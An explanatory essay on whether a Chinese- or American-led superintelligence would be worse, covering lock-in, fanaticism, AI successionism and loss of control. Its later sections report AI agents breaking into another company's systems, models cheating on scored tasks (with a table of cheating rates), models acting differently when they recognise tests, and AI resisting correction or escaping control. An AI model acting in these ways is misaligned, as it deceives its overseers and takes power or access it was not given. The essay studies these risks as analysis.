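Even by his own utilitarian standards, he thought a CCP-led future would miss most of what humanity could achieve. Over recent centuries people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and he had the impression that most of these changes began in the West. He expected further changes like these to matter enormously, and doubted that they would come from a society where a few party leaders held nearly all the power. He wrote that "Xi Jinping Thought surely isn't the last word" on morality. He also mentioned that China came last among 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% for the United States, but he gave this little weight.

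The claim about the West is weaker than the claim about power. Joseph Chu, a commenter, pointed to Mohism, a Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. Delaney noted that Soviet women entered the workforce earlier than Western women did. The philosophies he hopes will spread, such as effective altruism, are so rare in the West that an American government would be unlikely to lock them in. His better evidence is Taiwan, which shares much of mainland China's culture but is far more liberal and pluralistic. This suggests that party rule holds back moral change on the mainland, and that a different Chinese government could be much better.

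Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that Delaney had counted only the Western beliefs he liked. The belief that some acts and even some thoughts deserve eternal divine punishment is also more common in the West than in China, and it has far more Western followers than effective altruism does. Dai was torn and thought he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with the party. He considered both futures "incredibly risky".

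### How a near miss could lose most of the future's value

Delaney's conclusion that Chinese rule would be a great loss is not obvious if most people under it would live well. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, offers a way to make sense of the conclusion.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives human extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. Any other future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, at peace and on a restored Earth. It argues that this world could be worth very little on this scale because of a single moral error, even though most readers would hesitate to bet it on a coin toss.

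Digital minds are one example. Suppose their lives can go well or badly, and they come to vastly outnumber biological people. A society that treated them as property could be pleasant for every human and still waste most of its potential, and its citizens might never notice. The society might also adopt a false idea of wellbeing and fill the future with contented beings who have no knowledge or friendship, or it might ban some great good because its founders considered it unnatural.

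A toy model in the essay shows how one error can greatly reduce the value of the future. It treats that value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors, a society that scored 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth would have an average score of 0.82 but a value of only 0.1. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the expected value is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives would still score only 0.034, and one in a thousand would reach about 0.48.

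Lock-in would make such a moral error permanent, even if the government ruled kindly. In Delaney's CCP-led future, people could live comfortably in a society with little ability to learn, which would make every other mistake harder to fix.

The argument depends on a particular way of valuing outcomes. Someone who cares mainly that people are free to live as they choose would score the common-sense utopia highly, and would object to CCP rule simply because it is unfree. Forethought considers such easygoing views less plausible on close inspection, but many thoughtful people hold them. A low score also doesn't mean misery. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than the world today, and that the joy in it would be real.

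People will not necessarily miss a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might reach an excellent future in the same way if enough of them were free to look for it and had the power to act on what they found. This argument favours open societies over closed ones, but not American rule as such. Anyone who gives a Chinese-led future a score of 0.05 has to score an American-led one by the same standard, and a permanent American settlement based on the opinions of 2026 would very likely contain a serious error as well.

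### Certainty, enemies and the willingness to do anything

A regime whose values were slightly wrong would waste what people could have had, but one that wanted some people to suffer would do something much worse. Althaus and his co-authors think that fanatics are among the people most likely to want this. They describe fanatics as people who are certain that they possess the final truth, divide humanity into the good and the evil, and accept any means of defeating the evil. All three traits matter. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, and a dogmatist who hated nobody would have little reason to kill. Strong conviction is not enough, since Martin Luther King Jr. had it and rejected violence.

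They argue that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass killing since 1800, with Leopold II's Congo and the First World War as the exceptions. They left out accidental famines and epidemics because they wanted to know what people do on purpose. They reason that advanced technology should reduce accidental deaths and leave the future more dependent on what powerful people want. They say that they are not historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. A critic answered that the Mongols needed only a large military advantage, not an ideology, to slaughter their neighbours. If that is right, a pragmatic government with superintelligence could be dangerous too.

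Althaus and his co-authors also challenge Yudkowsky's hope that terrorists careful enough to build a superintelligence would distrust their own creed. They reply that fanatics could steal or copy the technology without acquiring humility. An AI that helped them become more like the people they wished they were might make them more devout. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming more tolerant, which suggests that technical skill can develop without moral caution.

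The account fits China less well than one might expect. The authors name only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and these have about 2% of the world's population. They think the CCP long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, although it remains authoritarian and enforces ideological conformity. They guess that between 5% and 25% of its members are true believers. One survey they cite found that 40% of party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. Someone who fears the CCP because of what Mao did therefore needs to explain why the party would return to his methods once it had more power.

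### A survey on eternal punishment

In February 2026 Althaus replied to Wei Dai's remark about hell, in the comments under Delaney's post, with results from a survey that he and his co-authors had run in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". Another statement was about building a system to make people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

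People often agree with many different statements in online surveys, so the researchers set a stricter standard. Respondents had to choose at least 5 on a seven-point scale of agreement, pick "Forever" from eleven durations of punishment, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. About 16–19% of the Chinese respondents met this standard, depending on the statement, compared with about 10–14% of the Americans. Althaus concluded that, if the results held up, worries about eternal punishment would count against a Chinese-led future.

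The researchers excluded most of their sample before reaching this result, keeping 1,084 of 2,980 people. They removed those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave impossible birth years. They also checked for inconsistent answers. One question asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and a later one asked what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers removed anyone whose two answers totaled more than 110%.

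Dai found a table in the supplementary materials which suggested that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal agony. He called this crazy and suspected an error or careless clicking. Althaus explained that the table used the unfiltered sample. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents gave a figure of 10% or more. Dai replied that if the Chinese respondents had been so much less careful than the British and American ones before filtering, those who passed the filter were probably less careful too.

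Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the data, replied that people answering at random would rarely meet the combined standard, and that the headline proportions barely changed when she put the excluded respondents back in. A rough calculation supports her first point. Someone answering at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and so would pass at most about 4% of the time. Random answers would therefore lower the Chinese figure. Respondents who habitually chose the most extreme answer are a bigger worry, because "Forever" was the last option on its list and the filters would catch only some of them.

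The sample is also small. If the six countries contributed equally to the 1,084 respondents, each had about 180, and chance could easily produce a gap of five or six points between two of them. The respondents were also online volunteers, not a cross-section of either country. The survey shows that a disturbing minority in both countries will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire. It can't show that Chinese people are more inclined to do so than Americans, and it provides almost no evidence about the officials who would control a Chinese superintelligence. Public opinion would probably matter least in the kind of dictatorship the lock-in argument describes.

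### Whether American rule would stay democratic

A Chinese analyst could make most of these arguments against the United States. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of suspected communists, with American encouragement and intelligence support. One of Althaus's co-authors acknowledged this in a discussion of their work, but blamed fanatical anti-communism, with its view of the world as a struggle between good and evil, rather than liberal democracy. The co-author added that a free press, courts and elections help democracies to admit and correct such crimes. Other commenters replied that Marxists similarly excuse Stalin by saying he betrayed communist principles. The point about correction is the stronger defence, although correction came too late to help the Indonesians, who could not vote in American elections.

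The defence also assumes that the courts and elections would survive. Dai doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI, wherever the AI was built. He expected that an economy run by copies of one central AI, or by systems that shared its values, would leave little room for the pluralism that Delaney valued. He also feared that Western subcultures would break away into self-sufficient colonies with vast computing power and make their own rules, possibly including rules about who deserves to suffer.

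Amodei shares part of this concern. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a small group might get around these safeguards, and he thinks some are already eroding. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass propaganda and the domestic surveillance that he later refused to allow the Pentagon. He also fears a drone army that a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation.

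Forethought describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could staff the state with AI loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that everybody trusted, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. All three could happen in Washington or San Francisco. A company that built the first superintelligence would at first answer to its unelected chief executive and board. The government would have to assert its authority before the company became too powerful to control.

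The United States starts with advantages that China lacks, including contested elections and judges who rule against the president. If those institutions held through the arrival of superintelligence, an American lead would leave far more room to correct moral mistakes than a Chinese one. How much safer an American lead would be therefore depends partly on whether Americans can keep their own government and AI companies from doing what they fear Beijing would do.

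## AI developers who would accept humanity's replacement

Some people who work on AI say they would accept a future without humans if AI carried on in their place. Writers call this succession, and its supporters successionists. People who trust Chinese engineers and people who fear the Chinese government can still agree that both the engineers and the government want humanity to continue. This self-preservation argument applies less to successionists because they don't regard human extinction as a failure.

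### Predicting, accepting and working for replacement

A person can predict that AI will replace humanity and still dread it. Yudkowsky, for example, expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and he campaigns to stop it. Someone who accepts replacement thinks it would be tolerable or even good, and someone who works for it chooses research, investments or policies to bring it about. Predicting replacement is weak evidence of a developer's values, but a developer who accepts it is a counterexample to the claim that every developer wants humanity to survive.

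Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, is hard to classify. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

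Two months later Musk sounded quite different. According to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng on a podcast interview, he refused to reduce people to a bootloader because humans have proved reliable and digital superintelligence has not yet done so. He said people might look like a tribe of chimpanzees beside such minds, but they are civilisation's most dependable safety net. This is an argument for keeping humans as a backup, and it would weaken as the machines proved reliable.

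Other people in the industry reject replacement by separate AIs but hope to upload their minds or merge with machines. Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" hides this larger group. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recounts that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a *New York Times* columnist asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel eventually said yes, then added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

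Torres thinks ordinary humans would soon die out in a world run by such "posthumans", who would find them useless and in the way. People's treatment of chimpanzees gives this fear some basis, although people also protect plenty of animals that are no use to them. Whether or not Torres is right, a developer who hopes to upload his own mind and leave his neighbours in peace may be naive about the consequences, but he does not want his neighbours to disappear.

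### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton has made the most detailed public case for succession by a leading AI researcher. He works in Canada and helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. He also shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his argument in four steps:

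1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree about how anyone should run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over. He accepts that this could go well or badly, but encourages people to feel positive about it. He considers this transition one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He argues that living things have so far mostly copied themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people would understand how the minds they design work, and those minds could design others. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

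Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but still wanted to influence what kind of AI took over. He compared the situation to Russia under the last tsar, when someone could see that change was needed and still want to know what the Bolsheviks planned. Sutton also gives no date for succession. Even if it is certain in the long run, a century's delay would let nearly everyone alive today live out their lives.

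The first step is the easiest to challenge because it describes a political situation that people could change. Governments with deep disagreements have still agreed to limit some weapons. If every developer hurries because they assume no such agreement on AI is possible, their belief in succession will help bring it about.

### AI as humanity's children

Successionists often describe AI as humanity's offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and Sutton has used Moravec's charts of computing power in his talks. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to celebrate AIs as descendants or be horrified by them as strangers. He also asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, a remark Landymore repeated in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will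 Wipe Out Humankind*.

Parents, however, do not usually expect their children to kill them, and they try to raise them not to. Patel pointed out that kinship alone is little reason to trust a successor, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He thought people should give AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as they do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but agreed that teaching general principles could help.

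At a gathering in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told the journalist Sigal Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI because developers had trained it on human writing. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel reported the conversation in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). By his reasoning, a library that outlived its readers would also preserve the human spirit, but few people would accept that as a substitute for being alive.

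### Whether a greater mind has a greater claim

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the New York event to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asks whether people should let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further and feel kinds of bliss that no human can imagine.

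Many moral philosophers accept part of this argument. If an AI can suffer or be happy, it seems arbitrary to ignore its welfare just because it runs on chips instead of neurons. A utilitarian might then prefer a galaxy of happy AIs to one planet of moderately happy people.

But an AI could be far more capable than any human and feel nothing. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander discusses what he would need to know before accepting AIs as successors. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. He would also be more willing to accept clearly separate individuals than a hive mind. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it might never develop art or music. If developers were wrong about any of this, they could replace humanity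 with something that had little or no value even by Faggella's standards.

The value of new minds does not justify replacing existing people. Eight billion people would die, most of them without having agreed to it, however happy their successors were. The argument better supports creating happy AIs alongside people. Some critics entirely reject judging futures by their total value. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for humanity's actual descendants, even if they spread through space more slowly and produce a smaller total of "objective 'utils'". Samuel similarly objects that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves.

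In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of these ideas. People who build something they think could kill everyone have to reconcile their work with their wish to be good. Some tell themselves that it's better if "the good guys" build it first. Successionism can relieve the same discomfort by making the worst outcome look acceptable. This explanation does not refute Sutton or Faggella, but if Kulveit is right, some developers may respond to growing evidence of danger by coming to accept extinction instead of slowing down.

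### De Garis, Schmidhuber and the accelerationists

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the Australian-born researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would fight to prevent it because the machines might exterminate humanity. He thought billions could die in the fighting. He said he was torn, but eventually sided with the Cosmists. He therefore accepted a serious risk of human extinction for the sake of building greater minds, which is different from wanting people to die.

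Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, predicted in talks and interviews from around 2017 that humans would not remain the crown of creation and that AIs would spread through the galaxy. He found grandeur in being a small part of that process. He also expected the AIs to be interested mainly in one another and to find most of their resources in space, so they would have little reason to fight people.

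The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start the "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) movement in 2022. He has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", as Vox reported, and he wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Someone with no allegiance to biology might still be happy for humans to survive, but would not slow AI development much to ensure it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Many people may use the label to express little more than a dislike of regulation, so its popularity is poor evidence of support for replacing humanity.

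The most famous remark about succession comes second-hand from Musk, who has long said that Larry Page, the Google co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. He repeated this under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk had an interest in telling the story this way because, as Fortune noted, he traced OpenAI's founding to the insult, and he was accusing the company of betraying its original mission.

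The physicist Max Tegmark has given a partly independent account of an argument between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Landymore repeats Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Together, the accounts make it likely that Page welcomed digital successors, but Tegmark's does not include the statement that human extinction would be fine.

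### How many developers hold the view

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether humanity's replacement would be acceptable. The closest is AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, which reports how 355 machine learning researchers divided their expectations between good and bad outcomes for humanity. Nearly four times as many people did not answer. Because the survey measured expectations, it does not show whether respondents who expected extinction would have found it acceptable.

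The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recalled in 2023 that more than 5% of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed human extinction considered it morally acceptable, and that about another 5% thought it would be good. These figures rely on his memory of his own conversations, and people with unusual opinions may have been more eager to discuss the subject. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that believers are few but hold very influential positions. *Why I am not a successionist* reports its author's impression that a large fraction of people in AI safety would choose replacement by a sufficiently good AI, which would mean that concern about AI risk does not guarantee loyalty to the human species.

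Samuel wrote that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event, but their attendance does not show that they would accept humanity's replacement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him that he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which suggests that even Faggella thought his own view was rare.

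Critics' lists may also exaggerate how many people would accept humanity's replacement. The website Extinction Bounties lists the biologist Michael Levin, who wrote that people should work out "what kind of beings deserve to inherit the future". That could mean replacement, but it could also mean better humans, or people and AIs living together.

Individuals can change their minds too. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", according to the magazine Arc. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised the term, which means the point when technological change becomes too fast to follow. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence.

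### From a belief to a laboratory's decisions

Most successionists who explain themselves expect a gradual or peaceful change. Sutton told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and in Singapore in June 2025 he said superintelligent agents would take several decades to create. This makes his view much less alarming than a plan to kill everyone. Still, it is hard to see how eight billion people would consent, and Sutton's four steps would lead to succession even if they didn't. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that in a 2015 talk he imagined that everything failed and AI killed everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

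Sutton does not run one of the large AI companies, and someone with his views who did would still need to please investors and customers, who pay for systems that do what people ask. A chief executive who privately welcomed humanity's replacement might therefore spend heavily on alignment just to sell a usable product. The belief would matter more in decisions where safety brought no commercial benefit, such as whether to delay a dangerous training run that competitors knew nothing about. Page's alleged view therefore deserves attention, because he still holds a large share of the votes in Google's parent company.

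A researcher can also influence policy without running a company. Sutton told his Singapore audience that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and urged them to resist it, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Many people who want humanity to survive share his fear that central authorities would abuse their power. His Openmind Research Institute, founded in 2023, will publish all its research so that "no country can dominate" it. Sutton's position would weaken a national race for secret technology, but would also make it harder to stop a dangerous system from spreading.

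### Whether nationality predicts the view

The best-known advocates of replacement, and many of their fiercest critics, mostly trained in North America, Europe or Australia. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, responded to Page and Sutton by telling Jacobin that they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime. Bengio and Sutton both work in Canada yet disagree about whether humanity needs to continue, so knowing that a developer is Canadian or American is little help in predicting their view.

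Successionist ideas have reached China. De Garis spent the last years of his career at Chinese universities and led an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University until he retired in 2010. In September 2025 Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents and that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". The Shanghai Municipal Government put a friendly summary, *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), on its website. Officials were evidently willing to publicise the speech, but a polite report of a famous guest's remarks does not mean that they or the audience agreed with him.

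Public statements by Chinese researchers that they would accept replacement are hard to find. Those who write about the long-term future tend to describe coexistence. Li Deyi's essay on the history of human knowledge, *智创未来，未来已来* (2025), describes a third cognitive revolution in which human and machine intelligence live and create together. Wang and Ma, two philosophers at Xiamen University, argue in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* that AI could in principle be conscious, which is a premise Faggella needs. But they use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AIs could form a harmonious society. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues for putting safety first.

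American newspapers have quoted several AI developers who would accept humanity's replacement, but Chinese developers who have said the same are hard to find. This may be partly because Western journalists have interviewed Silicon Valley's successionists at length but have much less access to engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou. Chinese researchers also have good reasons to avoid public statements that might embarrass their employers or the party, so any successionists among them might well keep quiet.

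## The view that control of the AI matters more than its builder's values

Developers may want to save humanity, rule it or replace it, but their aims will shape the future only if the AI they build carries them out. Some researchers think nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would do what its developers want. If they are right, developers with good or bad values would lose control of their systems in much the same way, and a government that raced a malicious rival to superintelligence would gain nothing by building it first.

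### How good intentions could make no difference

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect loss of control to be the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book. Their warning applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site). Yudkowsky had already argued this way about al-Qaeda programmers in 2004.

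On this view, a superintelligence differs from a rifle, which has no aims and fires roughly where the soldier points it. A superintelligence would make its own plans and act on them faster than people could check them, so its goals would decide what happened, whatever its developer valued.

Present training methods do not ensure that an AI has the goals its developers intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two weaknesses in these methods. First, developers reward a model for behaviour that only approximates what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Second, even when a model behaves as intended, developers know little about why. A model with the goal of helping people would act the same as one with the goal of winning only their approval, as long as somebody was watching.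 Testing does not easily distinguish the two, because the strongest models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently when they do. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark compares much of today's alignment work to training a committed Nazi never to say anything that reveals his views.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals could be deadly without hating anyone. More power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and so would staying switched on, which gives it a reason to resist correction. Rendall and his co-authors quote Stephen Hawking's example of a person who has nothing against ants but is in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill and drown them. Similarly, the good values of a superintelligence's developers would not protect people if the system itself had the wrong goals.

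Engineers usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares think there is no room for error with superintelligence. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and careful safety manuals and still caused an explosion. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people finish first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They want everyone to stop. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries might do that together.

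Their conclusion follows only if every developer's chance of keeping control is close to zero. If a good developer and a bad one each had a 2% chance, replacing the bad one with the good one would change the outcome 2% of the time. With an 80% chance each, it would change the outcome 80% of the time, and the winner's values would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers have almost no chance of keeping control. Rendall and his co-authors are less certain, and cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though most gave lower odds.

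### What current models do against their developers' wishes

Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident as evidence that models knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR both published reports on the incident.

Most failures are less dramatic. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that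 the rates for American developers' models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

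Google's three models support the view that intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. They come from one company in one country, yet one of them cheated almost eight times as often as another. Google's engineers are unlikely to have wanted this. But OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), which is unlikely to be luck. Some developers seem to have found better ways to prevent cheating, or to have tried harder.

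*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its headline from the worry that cheating on routine tasks is connected to seizing power, although the two are far apart. Some experimental evidence supports a connection. InternetUA's report mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Low misbehaviour scores may also understate the problem if a model recognises the test. And an error rate that is excellent for office work could still be far too high for a superintelligence, if one serious failure were enough to end human control.

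Eastmoney is a Chinese financial site, so Chinese readers could learn of these results within a day or so. An official in Beijing who accepted that American developers meant well would still have reason to worry about what they were building. He could not conclude from Gray Swan's figures that China was safe from an American accident.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies use chip controls and fast development to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would become militarily superior and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries decided they were better off accepting the same bargain. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

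Tegmark calls this strategy a delusion, whatever one thinks of democracy or China. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, would instead be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI. His main reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A Western push for speed would also virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and both would cut corners. He would have each country forbid AI it cannot control for its own protection, as it forbids unsafe drugs, while still building AI tools it can control.

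Amodei accepts that smarter-than-human AI could take over. He and Tegmark disagree mostly about whether the democracies would keep control of their AI, which is a technical question. Someone could therefore share all of Amodei's opinions about the Chinese Communist Party and still agree with Tegmark about control.

Tegmark also thinks that companies claiming to have a secret plan for controlling AGI are lying. A company that lost the race would be better off if the winner controlled its own AGI than if unaligned machines took over the planet, so it should want its competitors to have the plan. This argument is persuasive for two companies in California, but less so for a company that considers Chinese rule as bad as extinction, since such a company might well hide a working method from Beijing.

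A commenter under Tegmark's essay thought the main question was how the danger of losing control of AI compares with the danger of near-permanent authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and suspected that Amodei saw a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarian rule if nobody acted to prevent it. The second range is a guess, but someone who held both estimates could take loss of control seriously and still want to race, if he thought racing would reduce the risk of authoritarianism by more than it increased the risk of catastrophe.

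### Rejecting the race without trusting the rival

Tegmark's opponents could reply that he underestimates how bad a Chinese victory would be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to answer such opponents from their own premises. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They also allow that a state may consider being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction, and few supporters of racing take a darker view of the rival than that.

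Katzke and Futerman then argue that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A lead can be decisive only if the leader's AI improves very quickly, because rivals would otherwise keep pace or step in to stop it. But the AI would be hardest to control while it was improving that quickly, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones, and nobody would have time to invent replacements. A system that could defeat every army on earth would also be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped. They do not estimate the chance of escape, but they argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance should consider escape more likely than they otherwise would.

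War is the other main danger between states. If the Chinese government believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack the data centres first. Espionage would not solve the problem, because the United States would lose its lead if China could steal the American work, and China would have more reason to use force if it couldn't. Fear might lead even a government with no wish to conquer anyone to attack, and a malicious government would be at least as likely to do so.

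Katzke and Futerman admit that a fearful government could still choose to build. In their example, American officials are 90% confident that they could control a superintelligence, and think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will accept a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% one. The physicist Arthur Compton would have disagreed. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. But governments don't have to be that selfless to have a reason for restraint. If inspections brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, the same officials would do better to hold back, even if their opinion of China hadn't changed. Officials who were 99% sure of control would need that chance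 to be below 1%, unless they also counted the risk of war.

The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how little trust a state might need to hold back if it considered the race bad enough.

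The rival's values still matter because they affect one of those numbers. Suppose a government wants to rule the world so badly that racing alone is worth 12 to it instead of 2. It will then race whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states seek security instead of expansion. Their argument holds for a rival that would dominate others to make itself safe, and for an ambitious rival that expects to lose control of its AI and so would gain little by winning. It fails for a rival that wants conquest and is confident of keeping control.

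Rendall and his co-authors also consider it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. But they point out that the United States might lose the race, provoke a nuclear war during it, or win and then lose control of the AI. Only losing the race would put a hostile rival in charge, and racing might bring that about by persuading China to compete harder.

### Care as a reason to prefer one builder

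Gray Swan's results suggest a reply to all these writers. If some developers are much better than others at getting models to behave, then who builds the AI matters even to someone who fears only an escaped AI. China could then be the more dangerous winner even if its developers had excellent values.

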